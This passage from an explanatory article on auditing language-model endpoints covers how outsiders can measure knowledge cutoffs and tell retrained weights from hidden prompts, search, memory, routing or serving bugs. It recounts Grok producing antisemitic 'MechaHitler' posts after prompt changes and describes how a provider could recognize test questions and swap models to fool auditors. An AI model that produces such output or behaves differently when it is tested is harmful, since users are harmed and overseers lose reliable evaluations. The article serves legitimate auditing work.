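| November 2024 | 1.57 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| December 2024 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
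| January 2025 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| March 2025 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| **Stated cutoff** | January 2025 | September 2024 | August 2025 |

Gemini's score drops sharply within two months, while GPT-5's falls over seven. PELT is designed to detect sudden steps, so it reports two breaks for GPT-5, in June and October 2024, although the scores look more like one long decline.

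Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, fit a slope instead. Their benchmark has 200 four-choice questions a month about Chinese and US finance, from January 2023 to September 2026, and they plan to add each new month. They first test whether accuracy fell at all, then fit a high level $H$, a low level $L$ and a straight line between them:

$$a(m) = \begin{cases} H & m \le s \\ H - (H-L)\,\dfrac{m-s}{b-s} & s < m < b \\ L & m \ge b \end{cases}$$

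The last month at the high level is $s$, and the first month at the low level is $b$. The team reports $b$ as the model's boundary and repeats the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to measure how much $b$ varies.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, use a third rule: the cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance. Their test covers 2,226 US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

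These rules give quite different dates when applied by eye to GPT-5's news scores. The scores start to fall after May 2024, are halfway down in July or August, and reach the bottom in December. Two studies could therefore report effective cutoffs several months apart for the same model, even if its answers were identical in both.

### How far the stated dates are off

For each model, Pęzik's team compared the cutoff its developer published, the cutoff the model generated when prompted, and the dates of the breaks in its scores.

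| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
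| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The last break is within about three months of the developer's date for the first four models, but it comes six months early for Kimi K2 and ten months early for gpt-oss-120b. A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example, estimates that the overrun could be a few months, and recommends using the release date as the strict upper limit. An observer who suspects a silent update can't rely on that limit, because it holds only if the weights stay fixed after release.

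Pęzik's team suggests that models with two breaks went through separate training phases, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a later, thinner addition. That is plausible for a single model, but at least 13 of the tested models, from nine companies, have a break in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder after that, or the web data these companies share may cover later events less well. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no such drop, so the later questions were answerable. A tester can avoid mistaking a shared drop for the end of a training phase by comparing several models on the same questions, because a drop they share probably doesn't come from any one model's training.

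### Dating a model by the text it finds familiar

An earlier method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), measures how well a model predicts different versions of the same text, without asking it questions. It uses perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average next-token loss, the quantity that continued pretraining minimizes. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

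Cheng's team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. In an article about the British prime minister, a model that learned mostly from copies made before July 2026 would assign a higher probability to "Keir Starmer" than to "Andy Burnham", so the June version would have the lower perplexity. Most of the article stays the same from month to month, so the difference for any one page is small. With 100 articles, the results matched those from the full set, but with 50 they became less consistent.

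The method found the right month for models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019.

RedPajama's training data is public, so the team could look for the reason. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain many old pages. Software that removes duplicates had missed many of the copies, including some exact ones. In a version of the Pile without the extra copies of Wikipedia, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on which versions are most common in the training data, and older versions may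 greatly outnumber the newest.

Results on news articles have to be interpreted differently, because the articles don't change after publication. Cheng's team measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month and looked for the month when perplexity began to rise. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, the rise began at about that time.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeats the Wikipedia test on five more models. The test requires the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Leading commercial endpoints don't provide these probabilities, but if a model's weights are public, a tester could run the test before and after an update to see whether the minimum moved.

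### Why knowledge fades gradually

Training data contains relatively little text about its last few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all text about an event appears within three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. A collection that ends on 30 June then contains 94% of the text about an event from a year earlier, 50% for one from the end of March and 21% for one from the end of May.

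Fewer texts also mean fewer wordings of each fact. As the experiments with invented biographies showed, a model that has seen a fact in only one wording usually can't answer questions phrased differently. A major event may get enough coverage within days, while a minor one takes months, so accuracy averaged over many questions falls gradually. Developers may also stop collecting different kinds of data at different times, which spreads the decline over a longer period.

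How recent a model's knowledge is also varies by subject, for similar reasons. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and its scores on news questions dropped in February and September of that year. But when Qian and colleagues asked it about US economic data, its accuracy fell to chance for data from after mid-2021. Part of this gap may exist because the economic questions are harder, since far fewer pages report one month's mortgage rate than report a famous person's death. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, each in three wordings, and also found no consistent date. A cutoff measured on sports results may therefore be a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge of tax law is.

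### Asking the model for its cutoff

In May 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked GPT-5.5 for its training cutoff in three products. The answer was June 2024 in two of them and August 2025 in the third, while OpenAI's documentation gives 1 December 2025. In the thread *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), the user suspected OpenAI of secretly sending requests to an older model. Another user asked for the latest news on the war in Ukraine, without search, and got an account that stopped in June 2024. An OpenAI employee listed three possible causes: an outdated answer about the cutoff, routing to another model, or a mistake in the documentation or interface. The employee promised an update, but the thread contains no conclusion about the cause.

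The June 2024 date may come from an outdated line in GPT-5.5's system prompt. The developer dmarkin, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, found that the previous version, GPT-5.4, also named June 2024 and attributed the date to its system prompt. The documentation gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as August 2025. Another forum user got news up to June 2025 from GPT-5.4 without search, so its knowledge apparently extended well past June 2024. If GPT-5.5 received the same line, that could also explain the Ukraine answer, because a model told that its knowledge ends in June 2024 may end its account there.

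Like hidden instructions, a chat template, which formats a conversation before the model processes it, may state a cutoff date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) notes that the template for Meta's Llama models prints a fixed cutoff of December 2023. Llama 3.3 gave the same date when Pęzik's team asked, so it may have repeated it from the template.

Without such a line, a model has little evidence of its own cutoff, because its training data normally contains nothing about its own release but plenty about earlier models. The answer from gpt-oss-120b, September 2021, was also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The thin coverage of recent months may also make the data seem to end earlier than it does, and a developer may train a model to name a cautious date.

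Models' reports of whether they know individual facts are also unreliable. Qian's team had GPT-5 pick the value of an economic figure and then, in a separate question, pick a value and say whether it knew it or was guessing. GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time but claimed knowledge only 38% of the time. Among facts from the period its knowledge covered, it picked the right value for 75% of those where it said it was guessing, compared with 33% for later facts and about 27% by chance. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error, claiming to know facts dated up to early 2023, more than a year past the point where its accuracy fell to chance.

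Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. The forum users could therefore have learned more by asking the model multiple-choice questions about events in 2025 than by asking about its cutoff or the latest news.

### Questions that are hard to guess

A right answer is informative only if the model was unlikely to guess it. Pęzik's team rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday is always on 5 May. They also rejected one about the winner of the 2021 Grand National because it came from an article published in April 2022, a year after the race. They accepted a question about the skier Eileen Gu's exact score in an Olympic final. They concede that some guessable questions may remain, such as which of two named players won a tennis semi-final.

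By this standard, the prime minister question is a weak test. "Who replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026?" reveals that he left office, and a model trained on speculation about his successors could guess Burnham. A better question would require a detail that nobody could have foreseen, such as an exact vote total, and would not reveal the outcome.

The risk from guessing varies greatly between models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

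If these rates also apply to a question with two possible outcomes, a model that doesn't know the answer would be right by luck about 30% of the time when it guesses as often as Astra, and 2% of the time when it guesses as rarely as Argon. If the tester initially put the chance that an update had taught the model this fact at 10%, one right answer should raise it to about 27% for Astra and 85% for Argon. A test that forces a choice makes even a cautious model guess, so the tester should use many questions and compare the score with chance.

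A simple strategy can score higher than random guessing without any knowledge of the period being tested. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of the months in Qian's data, so always answering "unchanged" would score 78%. The team averaged accuracy separately over rises, cuts and unchanged rates, which lowers that strategy's score to a third. For numerical series, repeating the previous month's value picked the right option 47% of the time, and the team excluded those cases from its measure of knowledge.

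The date a tester attaches to a fact also matters. Li's team assigns each question to the month when its answer became public, so September economic data released in October is dated October.

A question's wording can also hide what a model knows. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reorganization of its local government. Many models knew about the change but gave the old facts unless the question mentioned it. For one group of places that the reform merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. A tester who didn't mention the reform would conclude that these models were out of date, while one who did would overestimate how often ordinary users get the new answer. When testing whether a model knows who is prime minister, it would make sense to ask both "Who is prime minister?" and "Who was prime minister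 on 1 August 2026?" and to report the results separately.

### Comparing answers before and after an update

Outsiders could have tested the January 2025 update that gave GPT-4o newer training data by asking the model 100 questions about events between its old and new cutoffs, once before the update and once after. In an invented example, 18 answers go from wrong to right, two go from right to wrong and 80 don't change.

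A sign test looks only at the 20 that changed. If the update made no difference to the model's chance of being right, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{0} + \binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{2}}{2^{20}} = \frac{2 \times (1 + 20 + 190)}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0004$$

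Such a result would be very unlikely by chance. This calculation is also called an exact McNemar test, and OpenAI uses it to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on safety tests.

The calculation assumes the 20 changes are independent. Suppose the 18 gains come from three events with six questions each, and the two losses come from two other events. A model that learns about an event may get all six questions right at once, so the evidence is really three events against two, which gives a p-value of 1. To avoid this problem, a tester can ask one question per event or count each event once. Li and colleagues group questions about the same fact for this reason. They also ask each question three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers.

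An update can make a model guess more often, so a small p-value doesn't show that the model learned anything. Pęzik's team compared a Mistral model with a version that other developers had trained further. On questions about 2025, the original declined to answer nearly all of them and got none of its 15 attempts right. The further-trained version got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which the team attributes to lucky guesses and grading errors. If the questions were the same, a sign test could count up to 20 gains and no losses, for a p-value of about 0.000002, even though the model had learned nothing new.

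Control questions help tell learning from guessing:

| Questions about | If the model learned recent facts | If it only guesses more often |
|---|---|---|
| Events before the old cutoff | Little change | More attempts, some of them right |
| Events between the old and new cutoffs | Many more right answers | A few more right answers and many more wrong ones |
| Events after the new cutoff | Little change | A few more right answers and many more wrong ones |
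| Invented events | Little change | More made-up details |

Testers can also use the older questions to look for damage. If a model gains 18 correct answers about recent events but loses 30 about earlier ones, the update may have taught it new facts but made it lose old ones. Invented events need the same style and level of detail as the real ones, or the model may reject them because they look odd. Search or hidden instructions could also produce the pattern in the middle column, so a tester has to rule them out before attributing the pattern to the weights.

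## Telling new weights from added information

A chatbot can start answering questions about recent events correctly without any change to its model's weights if the model receives search results, stored notes or new hidden instructions, or if the provider sends the questions to a different model. For example, Anthropic's apps give Claude Opus 5 a system prompt that lists the company's newest models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the 30 October version listed Claude Fable 5.1, and the 9 November version listed Fable 5.2, which came out that day. Opus 5 could therefore have given users a current answer about Anthropic's newest models on both dates, although its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, before either release.

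### Hidden instructions

The same prompt states that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude knows this "only from this notice". It also includes the current date and time. The date alone can produce new answers, because a model can use it to infer that a tournament scheduled for July is over.

A fact can also move from the prompt to the weights between versions. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump is president, because the model's answers would otherwise contradict that fact. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later knowledge cutoff. App users could get the same answer from both versions, but only the newer version's weights reliably contained it.

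A tester can avoid an app's prompt by using the programming interface (API). Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that updates to the app prompts don't apply to the API. But some providers add text to API requests too. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, even when he supplied his own system prompt. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply from OpenAI's side confirmed that the company added a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini requests and had failed to document this.

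Hidden text usually shows up in the token count, because providers charge for input and report its length. If the tester's own text has $n$ tokens and the provider reports $u$, the hidden part is

$$h = u - n$$

In August 2026, a developer sent an OpenAI model a short question about the date. The request used 61 input tokens without the search tool and 4,497 with it attached, the developer reported in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* (2026). The model ran no search, but its answer changed from 13 August to 14 August because the added text gave the date in a different time zone. Testers therefore need to leave the search tool out of the request, since an unused tool can still add information.

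The provider produces the token count, so this check also depends on trusting the provider. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user alleges that the reported usage for GPT-5.2 left out hidden text unless it exceeded 128 tokens. Several recent facts could fit within that limit.

Published system prompts only slightly help outsiders tell new weights from added information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Even Anthropic publishes only one version per current model, the one it uses in some chats with search turned off.

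### Search, notes and other models

Search can give a model new answers about itself as well as about the news. In July 2025, xAI said that its model Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. According to the statement, which Willison quotes, the searches found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The usual signs of search are links, slower replies and knowledge of news from the same day.

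Stored notes are harder to recognize because they affect only one user. The Claude app has separate settings for generating memory from past chats and for searching those chats, so a tester who turns off only one may still get an answer from an earlier conversation. A new account starts with no memory or past chats.

Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. Anthropic does this openly when a safety classifier blocks a request to a Fable model. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the apps switch by default, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Blocked requests about hacking techniques go to Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026. Fable 5.2 might therefore seem months out of date on cybersecurity only because an older model answered.

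API customers have to turn this switching on. When they do, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply names the model that wrote it, and a usage record lists every attempt. For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation go directly to the second model. The software identifies a conversation by its opening text, so a tester who repeats a question within the hour may not get an independent result.

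Switching between models has already complicated independent tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in its scores for Fable 5, while another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted refusals as failures. In a third test, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch was recorded in a separate log rather than in the reply. For example, if a model correctly answers 60% of questions about recent facts, its replacement correctly answers 10%, and 35% of the questions go to the replacement, the measured score falls to 42.5%.

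### Sudden changes in Grok and Claude

Grok's behavior changed abruptly three times in 2025, and each time xAI blamed the instructions or other software around the model. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder attributed this to a rogue employee who had changed the prompt. On 14 May, someone again changed the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

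On 8 July, Grok posted the antisemitic messages described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). According to xAI's explanation, reproduced on the page *Groks instructies*, a software update "independent of the underlying language model" was active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. A later post from the Grok account, quoted by Willison (2025), reported experiments to find the instructions responsible. These instructions included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

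Willison pointed out that the first of those lines did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company published its prompts by hand, and the public copy evidently lacked at least one version. Outsiders also had to take xAI's word that the weights were unchanged. The quick recovery is consistent with a change in software or instructions, but a company can also restore old weights quickly.

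Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that served Claude in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

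The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the top one. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5. In the running example, dropping "Keir" would raise "Rishi" from 8% to 80% and the correct new name, "Andy", from 2% to 20%, even though the model had learned nothing.

Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Complaints looked like ordinary variation at first, and the company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. With 0.8% of requests affected, 100 independent requests have a 55% chance of including at least one affected request. With 16% affected, ten independent requests have an 83% chance of including one. But a conversation tended to stay on the same server, so ten messages in a row could all be affected or all be fine.

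A more recent case shows why testing through the API helps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding product in March and April 2026. It lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. In one evaluation, the instruction reduced scores by 3%. Users noticed worse results in the product, but the API was unaffected.

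| Cause | How to exclude it | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Use the API and leave out the search tool | The provider runs no search of its own |
| Stored notes | Use a new account with memory and past-chat search off | The settings cover everything the provider stores |
| Hidden instructions | Use the API without a system prompt and check the token count | The count includes all hidden text |
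| Routing | Turn off switching and check the model name in every reply | The name is correct |
| Serving faults | Repeat over several days and on another cloud service | The services don't share the fault |

### A protocol for one endpoint

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the Claude Opus 5 endpoint on Anthropic's API will gain new knowledge. Anthropic promises that the weights behind this name won't change, so the test also checks that promise. The observer could proceed as follows:

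1. **Write the questions.** Choose 40 events from before June 2026 and 120 from June to November, with details that nobody could have predicted. Add 30 questions about consequences of the recent events, 20 about invented events, and 50 about obscure older numbers. Randomly set aside half of the 120 recent events as a reserve.
2. **Commit to them.** Put the questions, answers, grading rules and test dates in a file with a long random string, and publish the file's SHA-256 hash. Anyone can later confirm that the observer didn't drop inconvenient questions. The random string stops others from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash.
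3. **Record a baseline.** Send every question except the reserve three times, each in a new conversation, with no system prompt, tools or switching. Save the full replies, including model names and token counts. Repeat everything a week later to measure normal variation.
4. **Test control models.** Ask the same questions of an open model on a private machine, whose weights can't change, and of another Claude model. Also give Opus 5 the correct facts in its prompt, to confirm that it can answer the questions when it has the information.
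5. **Run a change detector.** Black-Box Border Input Tracking works if the endpoint allows a temperature near zero. Otherwise, the observer can compare many short replies, as Leshin and colleagues do.
6. **Repeat the test.** Do this after an alarm, and on the dates fixed in advance even without one. Send the reserve for the first time, and ask about the previous day's news.

One of the recent questions should be when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. The answer is 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the app, Opus 5 can get this date from its instructions. Through the API, it shouldn't be able to give the date, so a correct answer at baseline would suggest that similar hidden text reaches the API.

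Holding some questions in reserve matters because the provider can read any question the observer sends. If the provider trained the model on those questions, or stored answers to them, the model would do much better on them than on the reserved ones.

Now suppose the detector raises an alarm in February 2027 and the results are as follows. All of these numbers are invented.

| Result | First baseline | Second baseline | After the alarm |
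|---|---|---|---|
| Events before June 2026, right out of 40 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| Recent events, right out of 60 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| Their consequences, right out of 30 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Reserved recent events, right out of 60 | Not asked | Not asked | 29 |
| Previous day's news, right out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented events given made-up details, out of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure numbers answered as in the first baseline, out of 50 | — | 49 | 46 |
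| Recent events, open model, right out of 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recent events, other Claude model, right out of 60 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

If 28 of the 60 recent questions went from wrong to right after the second baseline and one went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in nine million tests. The model did about equally well on the reserved questions, so the provider hadn't simply prepared answers to the questions it had seen. The model also didn't invent more details about fictional events, so it probably hadn't just become more willing to guess. The control models didn't improve, so the questions hadn't become easier and Anthropic probably hadn't added the news to all its models.

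The model also failed on the previous day's news, which makes live search unlikely. If the token counts match those at baseline, a long hidden prompt is unlikely too. That leaves further training of Opus 5 or a redirect to a newer model. A different model would probably give different answers for many of the obscure numbers, as in the earlier audit by Fang, Feng and colleagues, but 46 of the 50 answers stayed the same, so further training is the most likely explanation.

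Because this would break Anthropic's promise, the observer should look for mistakes in the procedure before accusing the company. The observer could publish the file and the saved replies so that others can check the work, and could ask Anthropic for an explanation.

### Matching results to explanations

Other combinations of results point to other causes:

| Recent facts | Other answers | Further signs | Likeliest explanation |
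|---|---|---|---|
| Many right up to a new date, often with their consequences | Many obscure answers change | Alarm, no extra tokens | New snapshot or redirect |
| Many right up to a new date | Most obscure answers stay the same | Alarm, no extra tokens | Further training of the same model |
| A few right, but often not their consequences | Little change | Weak alarm or none, no extra tokens | Edit of a few facts |
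| A few right, usually with their consequences | Tone or format may change | Same extra tokens on every request, or a difference between app and API | Changed prompt |
| Right even about this morning | Little change | Links, slower replies, extra tokens that vary with the question | Added search |
| Right in one account only | Little change | Stops when the user deletes the notes | Stored notes |
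| Right in some runs and wrong in others | Obscure answers vary in the same way | Different model names in some replies | Routing of some requests |
| More right and many more wrong | Invented events get made-up details | Alarm | More guessing |
| No lasting gain | Odd characters or occasional nonsense | Alarm that varies with time or cloud service | Serving fault |

An edit to the weights and a changed prompt can look alike at first, because both may add only a few facts. Questions about a fact's consequences help separate them, since models generally reason better with a fact in the prompt than with one edited into the weights. This difference is a matter of degree, so the observer needs to test several facts and can use the token count as a second check.

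### What the protocol cannot exclude

A provider could hide retrieval from users. It could keep a database of news from June to November, search it before every answer and leave the retrieved text out of the token count. The model would then answer the reserved questions correctly and fail on the previous day's news, as in the example. A model with fixed weights could produce any finite set of answers that a retrained model produces, if it were given the right hidden text.

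Outsiders can partly check for new weights by sending meaningless prompts. A news database contains nothing relevant to a prompt like the single letter "x", so a lasting change in the model's replies to such prompts suggests new weights. But the software update that installed the database could also have changed those replies. Without evidence of deception, secret retrieval still seems less likely than ordinary training, because the provider would have to pay to process extra text on every request and hide a feature that companies usually advertise.

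A provider could also treat testers differently from other users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognize known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or replace the model on a fraction of requests. In the paper's experiments with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, a text comparison did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a version with less precise weights. Newly written questions are harder to recognize, and repeating the test many times helps detect partial replacement, but only proof from the provider, covering both the weights and the complete input, would rule out these tactics.

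### Testing whether a model learns from one user

The protocol uses facts from the news, so it can't show whether a model learned something from a particular user. To test that, an observer can use two accounts and invented facts, such as the name of the lighthouse keeper on a fictional island. A computer randomly assigns ten facts to account A and ten to account B. The observer discusses each fact only in its assigned account, wording it differently across several conversations, and never puts the facts online.

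A month later, the observer turns off search and uses each account to ask the model about all 20 facts, plus ten that the observer has not mentioned in either account. The answers about these extra facts show how often the model guesses correctly.

| Who answers correctly | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Each account knows its own ten until the observer turns off memory and deletes the chats | Stored notes |
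| Each account still knows its own ten afterward | Notes that the settings don't control, or weights kept for one user |
| Both accounts know all 20 | Shared weights trained on the conversations, or a shared database |
| Neither account knows any | No learning that the test could detect |

The random assignment makes even a small test informative. If account A gets its own ten facts right and none of B's, chance is a poor explanation, because there are 184,756 ways to choose ten facts from 20. The test is much worse at distinguishing private weights from private notes that the user can't see or delete, since either would give that user the right answers and leave everyone else's unchanged.

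If the model doesn't give the correct facts in either account, the provider may still have saved the conversations to train a later model. The observer can allow training on conversations in both accounts' settings, then repeat the questions when the next version comes out, using the API and a third account in which the facts have never been mentioned. Correct answers would suggest that the conversations had reached the shared weights. Failure would mean little, since the developer may have left those conversations out, or the facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn them.
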